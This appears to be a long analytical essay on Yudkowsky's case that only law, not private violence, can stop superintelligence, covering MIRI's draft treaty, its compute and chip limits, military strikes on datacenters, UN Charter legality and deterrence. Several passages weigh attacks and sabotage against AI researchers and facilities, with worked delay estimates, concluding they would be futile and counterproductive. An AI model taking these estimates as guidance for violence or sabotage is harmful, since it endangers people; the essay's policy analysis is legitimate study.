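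Yudkowsky argues only that people have good reason to be less afraid of force they can avoid. Hamowy's example defeats the claim that avoidable force is not coercion, which Yudkowsky doesn't make. Yudkowsky is right about fear, but the gangsters' neighbors have still lost the use of several streets. AI companies would likewise lose the freedom to build what they want, and announcing the ban isn't enough to justify that. Yudkowsky justifies it by the danger of extinction, so anyone who rejects that premise can accept everything he says about predictable force and still oppose the ban.

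Hayek thought lawmakers would seldom pass oppressive rules if they had to live under those rules themselves. Gangsters exempt themselves from the rules they impose, and walk through their own neighborhood whenever they like. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would, at least on paper, bind the countries that impose it. It would forbid the American, British and Chinese militaries, along with everyone else, to develop more powerful AI, and a country that joined late would have the same rights and duties as the founders.

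### Laws that nobody can obey

One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* commented that they could follow the reasoning but found it strangely unintuitive, and realized the next day that this was because they live in Russia. Officials there, the reader wrote, want laws that everyone breaks. Calling the war in Ukraine a war is a felony. The fraud statute is broad enough to cover almost any business, and the authorities used it against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny once he began his investigations. An official who wants to punish someone can always find an offense and call the punishment the rule of law.

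Fuller's Rex governed much like this, demanding the impossible and then judging as he pleased. People in Russia can easily name the source of force, but that doesn't tell them how to stay safe. The reader added that, at least before the war, people who stayed out of the government's sight could mostly expect to be left alone. Another commenter argued that capricious violence is common wherever officials routinely make exceptions to their own rules, and gave the example of prosecutorial discretion, the freedom to choose whom to charge, which is broad in the United States.

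Yudkowsky limits his claim to high-functioning states, so he isn't calling Russian law avoidable. That leaves a problem for his treaty, which has to cover Russia too. The Russian reader thought that a ban might work no worse there than elsewhere. The government first tried technical means of blocking VPNs, which people use to get around censorship. When that failed, it ordered technology companies to block customers who used them, and the companies began to do so. A government like that could probably close its datacenters. But it could also accuse any inconvenient engineer of illegal AI research, and the engineer would have no sure way of avoiding arrest. A worldwide ban could prevent superintelligence and still, in some countries, fail the standard Yudkowsky uses to distinguish law from banditry.

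### Parliament and the American colonies

The commenter who raised prosecutorial discretion also had a more basic objection. They agreed that predictable punishment is better than chaotic vigilantism, but said the essay gave no argument for assuming that states are predictable and private people chaotic. They cited the English Civil War as a counterexample, arguing that Parliament was justified in taking up arms against Charles I because it kept to norms that the king was violating, not because of its official standing. The commenter concluded that nobody should expect or hope that sane people with no other recourse will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

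The English Civil War is a less helpful historical example than it looks. Parliament was already part of the English state, with its own procedures and centuries of precedent, so the war set one branch of government against another. Parliament also followed its own norms less closely over time. By the time Charles went on trial in 1649, the army had expelled the members likely to object, and those who remained had set up a special court to try him. Charles refused to enter a plea and asked what lawful authority had brought him there.

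The commenters also argued about the American Revolution. One remembered it as a defensive war, fought by people who had first declared a new government. Another replied that the fighting began at Lexington and Concord in April 1775 and the colonists invaded Quebec that summer, but they did not declare independence until July 1776. A third objected that if declaring oneself sovereign made violence lawful, anyone could do it, including the "sovereign citizens" who claim that American law doesn't apply to them. The person who had brought up Charles I replied that the Continental Congress never relied on a declaration alone. In this commenter's view, Congress claimed to be defending specific rights that English law already recognized, and it needed that claim to keep enforcing old rules about matters like property.

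These cases show that a body can have a decent claim to use force before anyone recognizes it as a state, and that a recognized government can lose its claim. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't explain how either happens. But Parliament and the Continental Congress debated in public, commanded armies and took over governing. People could find out what these assemblies wanted and, up to a point, avoid their force by complying. An individual who attacks an executive's house does none of this. If legitimacy comes from following public rules, as the commenter believes, the attacker lacks it for the same reason Charles I supposedly lost it.

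### If the law refuses to act

Another reader asked Yudkowsky what should happen "when the Law refuses to act", given how much technology companies can spend to prevent a ban, and whether any fundamental moral principle makes violence by non-state actors always wrong. Somebody answered that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, the result is extinction. Somebody else pointed out that violent opponents of AI would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than winning in a legislature. According to the reader from Russia, Russian dissidents have similarly argued against Molotov cocktails because Putin's people are better at violence than they are. None of these points answers the question about a moral principle.

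The argument about predictability is part of the answer. Even when legislators do nothing, victims can't foresee a private attack any more easily, or know how many other people have private rules of their own. Any faction that loses a vote, including accelerationists, could say that the law has refused to act. American opponents of AI also still have elections even when they lose a vote, and one of the commenters on the American Revolution thought political violence was useful only where people had no alternative such as democratic elections.

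But someone who expects human extinction within a few years has little reason to value a predictable legal order above survival, since nobody would be left to live under it. Yudkowsky's distinction identifies the harms of private violence, which are fear and disorder, but doesn't prove that they are too great to accept. He therefore relies on his claim that private attacks can't prevent extinction to rule them out.

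## How a treaty ban would be enforced, and whether that would be lawful

The state force that Yudkowsky prefers exists so far only in draft treaties. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for MIRI, which has fifteen articles and a commentary. It sets out the steps between discovering a forbidden datacenter and destroying it, which the 2023 op-ed left out. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law", which matters most in the articles on the use of force.

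### The limits

The treaty would measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Under the thresholds in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² operations. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ to train a new system, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, so new systems would be limited to less than a tenth of its training computation. People could keep using most of the AI they already have.

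Governments can't measure from outside a building how much computing happens inside, so the treaty would control chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. This threshold is twice the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward. MIRI thinks this is practical because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

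The chip limit protects some of the training limits better than others. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running constantly at that speed, which nobody achieves in practice, a hidden cluster just within the chip limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about ten weeks to reach 10²³ and one week to reach 10²². A small group could therefore break the rule on further training long before it could break the main prohibition.

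Better algorithms would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a system that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require monitoring. They therefore want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing needed to train it. They would also ban the design of more efficient AI chips.

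Their plan also assumes that inspectors mainly need to watch training. In August 2025, they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to do much toward creating superintelligence themselves. Once AI systems can do research toward superintelligence, inspectors would also have to police how people use them, which the draft says would probably be harder and perhaps impossible.

### From suspicion to a strike

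An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. If one treaty member suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the accused would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

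Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Any member could take them if it had credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacking government would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

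No member would need the Council's permission to attack, because the Council would review the attack only afterwards. The Council would also decide by consensus, so as long as it had two members, either could block an inspection of its own datacenters or a finding that it had attacked without good reason. Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese intelligence services to check on each other in any case. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has a council of fifteen that decides by majority, which removes the two vetoes. But under that version, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

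A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, after surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it to enforce the ban.

### The North Korea example

Yudkowsky's example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is a North Korean datacenter full of stolen chips. If American or Chinese intelligence found it after the treaty took effect, North Korea, as a non-member, would not have to explain it within five days or admit inspectors. The coalition could ask for access and tighten sanctions. But North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these did not stop its weapons program.

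The United States and China would then deliver the warning Yudkowsky proposes. A joint warning would carry more weight than one from the United States alone, since North Korea depends heavily on Chinese trade. If North Korea still refused, the coalition would destroy the datacenter with conventional missiles and publish its reasons. Yudkowsky would accept the risk that North Korea might respond with nuclear bombs.

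This judgment depends on how likely the datacenter is to cause extinction, compared with how likely North Korea is to retaliate. As a rough calculation, suppose retaliation would kill ten million people, and the datacenter, if left alone, might kill all eight billion. The strike saves lives on average if the chance of extinction is more than 1/800 of the chance of retaliation. If the chance of retaliation is 10%, a 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction is enough. Many people who find Yudkowsky's pessimism absurd could accept the strike under these assumptions.

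The same calculation is much less favorable for a strike on Russia, his example in 2023. If a nuclear war with Russia would kill four billion people and Russia were certain to retaliate, as he then supposed, a strike would be justified by this calculation only if the datacenter had at least a 50% chance of killing everyone. Both calculations assume that the strike works. If it only delayed the project for a few months, the coalition would have to risk retaliation again, and the holdout would know to hide its next datacenter better.

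### What the UN Charter allows

A strike on North Korea could follow rules that a coalition had published years before and still be illegal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) sets out the two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Yudkowsky relies on threats, which Article 2(4) also forbids, so if the missile strike would be illegal, the warning before it probably would be too.

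The coalition's treaty would not bind North Korea, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, a rule codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. North Korea could therefore claim to be defending itself against the missiles, even though the coalition's members had agreed not to regard Protective Actions as aggression. The coalition would have a somewhat better case against a member that cheated, since that country would have accepted Protective Actions when it signed. But the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties, and lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent in advance to an attack on itself.

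Scher and colleagues base their case on Article 51. They declare in their draft that superintelligence could arise so fast that self-defense may require acting first. Many lawyers accept that a state may act shortly before an enemy attacks. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). In his view, a state may strike at its last opportunity to defend itself, provided the enemy is able to attack and has irrevocably committed to doing so.

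A datacenter close to producing superintelligence could well present a last opportunity to act. But the North Koreans would presumably be trying to build something useful to them, and on Yudkowsky's theory it would kill people because they had lost control of it. They would not be committed to attacking anyone, so the strike would fail even Schmitt's test. The coalition's best argument would be Schmitt's separate point that states deserve more leeway when their existence is threatened. He makes that point about Iran, whose leaders had spent decades calling for Israel's destruction.

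Yudkowsky has cited Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 as a precedent. It shows that governments do such things but is a poor precedent for their legality. All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487 (1981), which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted inspections, whereas Israel had not joined. In Yudkowsky's example, the attackers belong to the AI treaty and the target doesn't, which might win the attackers more sympathy. But Article 2(4) protects a state whether or not it has signed an arms control treaty.

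### How lawyers judged the strikes on Iran

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. MIRI's draft lists both operations as precedents for Protective Actions. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense of Israel, but at the Council's emergency meeting only Israel clearly supported it.

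Many international lawyers were just as unpersuaded. Middle East Eye quoted Marko Milanovic as judging Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal". Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that a pre-emptive strike always needs Security Council authorization. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, published a petition by scholars who considered both countries' strikes illegal. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill pointed out that negotiations were continuing and that no public evidence showed Iran preparing a nuclear attack. He warned that letting states act against threats that might materialize at some indefinite time would make self-defense "virtually synonymous with preventive war."

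The strikes had some defenders. Schmitt thought both sides had a respectable argument. Another contributor to the Lieber Institute's site concluded in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* that Israel had faced an imminent attack. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, agreed with the critics that preventive self-defense is unlawful, but defended the strikes as an escalation of a war Israel was already fighting with Iran. These defenses would offer little support to a coalition that bombed a datacenter in a country that had neither attacked it nor planned to.

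Gill notes that other states have sometimes tolerated force that had no clear legal basis, and he suggests the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as examples. He thinks such force is excusable only if a negotiated settlement is practically impossible and the attacker does no more than the emergency requires. MIRI's conditions for Protective Actions are similar, so a government that kept to them might escape serious punishment, though it would probably still break international law.

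A Security Council resolution would make the strike legal. MIRI's draft mentions appealing to the Council before using force but does not require its approval. If the United States and China jointly asked for a resolution against North Korea, they might get one, though Britain, France or Russia could veto it. Russia would certainly veto a resolution against itself. The legal route is therefore most likely to work against weak countries and is unavailable against the permanent members.

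A strike without a resolution could still be predictable and avoidable, but the governments that launched it would be breaking the most important rule that already binds them. This is awkward for someone who argues that only law can prevent extinction.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Governments might threaten one another's AI projects even without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which tries to dominate the others through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with means such as cyberattacks. This may deter it from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

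The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares its analysis to the study of that doctrine, and denies that it recommends attacking anyone. It argues that states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, and suggests ways to make the resulting standoff stable.

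MAIM requires much less of governments than MIRI's treaty. Rivals need not trust one another, admit inspectors or agree that superintelligence would kill them, because fear of another country's dominance is enough to make them act. But they have no shared rule about which projects are forbidden. A government may not know which training run will provoke an attack, and its rivals may misjudge what it is building. MAIM is therefore much worse than a treaty by Yudkowsky's standard, which is that people should be able to foresee and avoid the use of force.

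*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race, but expresses doubt that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently. It also identifies a way that deterrence could fail. If companies protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten them with, and every dispute about a datacenter would begin close to war.

### Escalation, tyranny and holdouts

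A strike might start a war even if it were legal. MIRI proposes publishing the conditions for attack in advance so that no government crosses a line by mistake, though a government that would rather fight than submit could still cross it deliberately.

Strikes can also damage the inspections a treaty depends on. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 disabled nuclear facilities under international safeguards and ended inspectors' access to them, as Opinio Juris notes. Estimates of the damage to the nuclear program varied widely, and some suggested that Iran could recover within months. According to Middle East Eye, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again hours after Oman's foreign minister announced that Iran had agreed never to have the material for a bomb.

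Another objection is that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought the same about nuclear weapons. Governments then slowed their spread for decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, never had to tell ordinary people what to do. Most people would hardly notice a rule against building superintelligence, because they don't have billions to spend on smuggled chips.

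MIRI's draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some of their organizations. It would also forbid researchers to publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They cite as a precedent American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated some information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment it is created. Whether this secrecy rule violates the constitutional right to free speech remains unsettled.

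They concede that governments could abuse these powers, but think tyranny is more likely on the present course, because a few people might gain control of an obedient superintelligence. This argument will appeal mainly to readers who, unlike Yudkowsky, think such control is possible with current methods.

The great powers may also refuse to join. According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect the two countries could together persuade or pressure nearly everyone else, partly by denying AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, because both feared nuclear war.

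The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging than he makes it sound. The superpowers kept their own bombs and asked other countries to do without, whereas the United States and China would have to give up the most advanced AI themselves. Their task is easier in one respect, because a bomb can protect the country that owns it, while superintelligence, if the pessimists are right, would kill its makers too. A leader who believed that would have little reason to cheat, but one who didn't would see a chance to overtake everyone who had stopped.

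The NPT has also failed to stop four countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew. The world has survived these failures, but the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft compares the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, even one failure of an AI ban would be catastrophic. Nuclear history supports Yudkowsky's claim that rival powers can slow a dangerous technology without a world dictatorship, but it offers no example of them stopping one everywhere for decades. Even a few years' delay, though, could give researchers time to make AI safer.

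### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No treaty banning superintelligence existed at the start of December 2026. In September, world leaders at the United Nations had called for pacing and coordination in AI development. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, but asked for practical solutions. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and other American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress has not passed the bill, which would not bind other countries.

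International lawyers have begun to work on the subject. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, called on them to treat regulating AI as urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued in November that governments can constrain development of the most advanced AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

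MIRI expects governments to reach a ban in stages, if they reach one at all. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Until they finish negotiating, a government that bombed a foreign datacenter would be enforcing a rule it had not agreed to follow.

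## The argument that private attacks would not stop AI

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that an attack would do no good, even while no treaty is in force. He asks critics to imagine a headline announcing his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters, then asks whether they would conclude that nobody would ever build superintelligence. He says they respond with blank stares.

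Mowshowitz says pessimists say so much about whether violence works because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral, but its futility still needs an argument.

### The premises

Yudkowsky makes his case through examples, which come down to four premises:

1. A ban on superintelligence works only if it holds everywhere, because a superintelligence built in any country could kill people in all of them.
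2. The executives, researchers and companies now developing AI are replaceable. If one stops, others continue.
3. Companies want more AI chips than manufacturers can supply, so the chips that a ruined company would have bought go to its rivals.
4. A small cut in research therefore brings only a small delay, and it does not save a proportional share of lives.

An attacker can at most stop some of the work in one place for a while. If the pessimists' premises are true, the rest of the work continues and everyone dies slightly later.

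Yudkowsky had already insisted on a universal ban in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, and in 2026 he used Iceland to illustrate why. If datacenters were legal only there, a company could still build superintelligence in one of them and kill people far from any datacenter. He made the same point to people proposing a national ban on new datacenters, who later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations. A national law can spread through trade rules and imitation, but an attack on one company leaves the others free to continue unless it frightens them into stopping.

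He argues that the people building AI are replaceable by imagining that some of them stop voluntarily. If the head of a leading laboratory decided the work was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, the owners would fire him and appoint someone else. If the owners closed it themselves, the researchers would take jobs at other companies. He also thinks no single researcher holds an indispensable secret. Many people are looking for the missing discoveries, and if one of them dropped out, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later.

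It follows that a researcher who resigns in protest hardly slows AI either. Yudkowsky thinks researchers are right when they tell themselves that others would take their place, whether or not that excuses them.

Hiring figures partly support this argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates that the total staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a company that lost 5% of its staff would regain its old size within two to four weeks. But these figures count all employees, and a company can replace an accountant more easily than a leading researcher.

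One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar objection, arguing that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had tried and failed to compete by spending money. Their experience suggests that exceptional people are scarce. That scarcity matters much more to any one company than to the field, because if one company lost its best researchers, a rival with similar people would take the lead. Another reader replied that China was perhaps one or two years behind the United States, and that a delay of that length would not make extinction less likely. MIRI estimates the gap at only about six months.

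### Coal plants and puppies

In some campaigns, each small success does some good. Yudkowsky gives the example of preventing one coal-fired power plant from opening. Even if every other plant keeps running, less carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere and the world is slightly less warm a century later. Similarly, an opponent of abortion who persuades one state to outlaw it might regard a thousand fewer abortions a year as a solid achievement.

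Superintelligence, as Yudkowsky describes it, would kill everyone once someone built it. On this view, shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of the people.

Some critics think anyone certain of extinction would turn violent. He answers them with his comparison to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer. Someone may be desperate enough to offer up their soul, he writes, but "the Devil is not buying," meaning that violence would not prevent extinction, however desperate the person.

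A reader objected that this comparison misdescribes how an attacker reasons. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an AI executive helps drive the race, and the attacker probably thinks that removing him would gain time. The reader instead compared the attacker to a parent who kills cigarette smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from returning. *Taking political violence seriously*, a LessWrong post, also calls the puppies "a poor analogy", because it is much more reasonable to think that killing a researcher would slow AI. Its author describes a friend who insisted that superintelligence was impossible, apparently because he felt that believing in it would make him want to kill the people building it. The puppy comparison would not help him, because he already thinks he knows how violence would work.

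The smoker example is the better comparison. Smoking does cause cancer, just as AI companies do advance AI, but killing smokers would not help the daughter. The puppy example is still a good answer to critics who think high stakes alone make violence reasonable. It doesn't establish that attacks on AI companies are futile, because that depends on how the industry responds to losses.

Yudkowsky also draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1945, many people feared that every country would acquire them and eventually use them. These people worked for international limits rather than attacking the owners of uranium-mining companies to prove how frightened they were, because such attacks would not have changed why countries wanted the bomb.

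### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers will reach the threshold for superintelligence in 36 months if their number stays the same, and that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of that number. If 5% of them leave for good, progress continues at √0.95, or about 97.5%, of its old speed. The work then takes 36 / 0.975 ≈ 36.9 months, about 0.9 months longer. If the field replaces them after six months, the delay is only 2.5% of six months, or less than five days.

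*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) derives a square-root rule from a mathematical model in which researchers either discover something new or catch up on what others have found. The faster the community advances, the more often its members have to catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a milder rule, raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. Yudkowsky makes the same general point when he says nine women can't produce a baby in one month. The table shows that the choice of rule makes little difference here.

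| Speed of progress is proportional to | Delay if 5% leave for good | Delay if 5% are missing for six months |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of the number of researchers | 0.9 months | 0.15 months |
| The number of researchers to the power of 3/4 | 1.4 months | 0.23 months |
| The number of researchers | 1.9 months | 0.30 months |

More realistic assumptions mostly shorten the delay. If the number of researchers would otherwise double every year and the threshold is 36 months away, the permanent loss under the square-root rule delays it by only about 0.6 months, because faster progress by the end makes up the shortfall sooner. The remaining researchers would also still have all the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts computing power as a research input alongside people, and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training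 models. By that measure, losing 5% of the people reduces the total research effort by less than 2%.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the usual assumption that having more people work at once can always speed up research. If there is a limit to this speedup, a field close to it would slow down even less if some of its researchers left.

The example also greatly exaggerates what one attacker could do. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have 5,000 researchers, so 5% would be about 250 people. Under the square-root rule, one average researcher leaving the field for good would delay the threshold by less than three hours. Some researchers matter far more than the average, but nobody can reliably tell in advance who will make the next important discovery.

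### Sabotage

The argument applies to sabotage of equipment and software as well as attacks on people. Sabotage interrupts one company's work until it repairs the damage, while its rivals keep working and manufacturers keep making chips. Suppose sabotage stopped all work for a month at a company that does a fifth of the world's AI research. Under the square-root rule, the field would lose about a tenth of a month's progress, or three days. If the company were ahead of its rivals and shared nothing, the delay could be as long as a month, or three weeks if a rival were three weeks behind.

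*You can't trust violence*, another LessWrong post, acknowledges an important difference between damaging property and hurting people but argues for calling both violence. Many people already use the word that way, and a movement can't restore its reputation by arguing about definitions. Owners may also use force to protect their property, and arson can hurt people. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that hospitals and emergency services share cloud providers and datacenters with AI companies, so damaging these facilities could kill people who have nothing to do with AI.

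A commenter on that post doubted that sabotage by a small group would harm everyone else who worries about AI. The commenter thought radical environmentalists had formed separate movements without much effect on mainstream climate activism. *You can't trust violence* draws the opposite lesson from the word "ecoterrorist". Its author looked up what ecoterrorists had done and found little besides arson and tree-spiking, but these few acts had made environmentalists in general seem more radical than they were. The word is evidence that their reputation suffered, but not that they lost a fight over any particular law as a result.

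### Whether a delay could help

The pessimists can't dismiss delay entirely, because they want time for a treaty. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that closing Google's AI laboratory might give the world months to pass global legislation or learn to make AI safe. The reader was defending local efforts in general, which can add up and encourage other places to follow, but somebody could try to justify an attack the same way.

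Whether the extra time helps depends on how the attack affects negotiations. In the worked example, losing 5% of researchers for six months gains less than five days. If outrage over the attack delayed a treaty by a week, the world would have less time to agree on one than before. Another reader answered that some local efforts help build a coalition for global action, whereas political violence makes that harder.

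A commenter also complained that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that individual violence doesn't help at all with the claim that it helps less than peaceful action. This criticism is fair, since he can't show that no attack would ever gain time, and he himself supposes that the loss of one researcher might delay a particular discovery by a few months. But he doesn't need the stronger claim, because an attack that gains a little time is still a bad plan if it damages the only effort that could use that time.

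The arithmetic doesn't account for fear. One reader suggested that an attacker may hope to frighten the whole industry, since people want money and prestige but don't want to die for them. If thousands of researchers quit, the delay would be much longer than the formula predicts. *Taking political violence seriously* concedes that violence on an enormous scale might stop the work for a time, but only if a huge conspiracy acted all at once without anyone giving it away. The post argues that a worldwide ban would be much easier to achieve because campaigners can pursue it openly and through a series of smaller laws, although its author isn't sure that a ban is the right goal.

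The premises could also stop being true, because they describe an industry with several close rivals. If one company got years ahead and kept its methods secret, losing it could delay superintelligence by years. But according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), once AI systems are as capable as human researchers, adding computing power could speed up research. Individual people would then matter even less, and the supply of chips, which only governments can restrict worldwide, would matter more. If the replaceability argument did fail, the pessimists would have to rely on their other objection, that attacks are wrong even when they work.

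### How attacks could make things worse

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that executives who feared for their lives would deploy more powerful AI sooner, hoping that technological superiority would protect them. Their companies would cite security to justify classifying research, canceling outside audits and removing whistleblower protections. Governments would have an excuse for surveillance and asset seizures, and payment processors and web hosts might refuse to serve AI safety organizations. Researchers and investment would move to more secure places.

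The post also predicts that China, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop dealing with any movement associated with such violence. This would especially damage Yudkowsky's plan, which depends on an agreement between China and the United States. *You can't trust violence* similarly predicts that governments would start treating AI as a security matter, with less public oversight and less international cooperation.

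These predictions are guesses, and *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* presents only one side. A commenter pointed out that supporters of terrorism were unlikely to correct its mistakes. The author replied that two AI systems had checked it, and that one had recommended including the best case for violence. The author left that case out for fear of being quoted out of context. Some of the predicted effects might also slow AI down. For example, a company that hides its research makes it harder for other companies to build on that work.

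Yudkowsky cites as further evidence that some accelerationists taunt pessimists for staying peaceful. He argues that they would be afraid to provoke violence if they expected it to hurt AI more than it hurt the pessimists. This is weak evidence, because people often taunt one another without calculating the consequences. A reader also said that one of the posts he quoted was a joke by someone trying to make Yudkowsky's own point.

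The aftermath of the attack on Altman's home in April 2026 is better evidence, though it is only one case. OpenAI went on developing AI. Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI faced questions even though they had condemned the attack. According to Mowshowitz, at least one person cited the risk of violence in calling for an end to "non-expert activism".

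## What research says about violent and nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that, according to statistics, movements with nonviolent doctrines achieve their stated goals more often, "especially in states that otherwise have functioning police". He adds that factions which abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then fail. He doesn't name a study. Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim about violence: "Nothing hurts your cause more."

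Research supports the claim about success rates fairly well. The evidence that violence reduces sympathy for a movement is weaker, and hardly any research looks at attacks by one person on a company executive.

### Campaigns against governments

Before beginning the best-known study of violent and nonviolent movements, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth had studied terrorism, civil wars and revolutions, and suspected that only force had ever brought about major political change (Harvard Gazette, 2019). Nobody had checked this systematically, so Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent two years collecting data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory.

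Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), reported that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They counted only organized, lasting campaigns that acted repeatedly against the same target. They judged success by comparing what a campaign had demanded with what the government then did.

"Why Civil Resistance Works" attributes the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns partly to participation. More people will join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a larger movement puts more pressure on a government. A government can also justify shooting armed rebels more easily than unarmed people, and if it shoots unarmed people it may lose foreign support and the obedience of its own soldiers. Officials are more willing to bargain with, or even join, opponents who aren't trying to kill them.

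Some of this applies to AI. Campaigners for a ban need many supporters, and they would like AI company employees to change sides, which is less likely if those employees fear for their lives. But PauseAI does not face an army that might refuse to fire on it, so it can't expect to gain much from outrage at repression.

Stephan and Chenoweth also distinguish nonviolent resistance, such as boycotts and mass refusal to cooperate, from lobbying, electioneering and legislating. Most of what MIRI and PauseAI do therefore falls outside the study's definition of nonviolent resistance, and the 53% figure is weak evidence about the chances of passing a law against superintelligence. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the campaigns in the study, though on a tiny scale.

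Campaigns of both kinds have since become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth argued that nonviolent resistance was already losing effectiveness before the pandemic, partly because governments had learned to respond more cleverly and partly because the movements themselves had changed. According to Chenoweth's figures in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Nonviolence's advantage over violence has still grown, from about two to one to about four to one. The average movement also shrank, from as much as 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% later.

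### Terrorist groups

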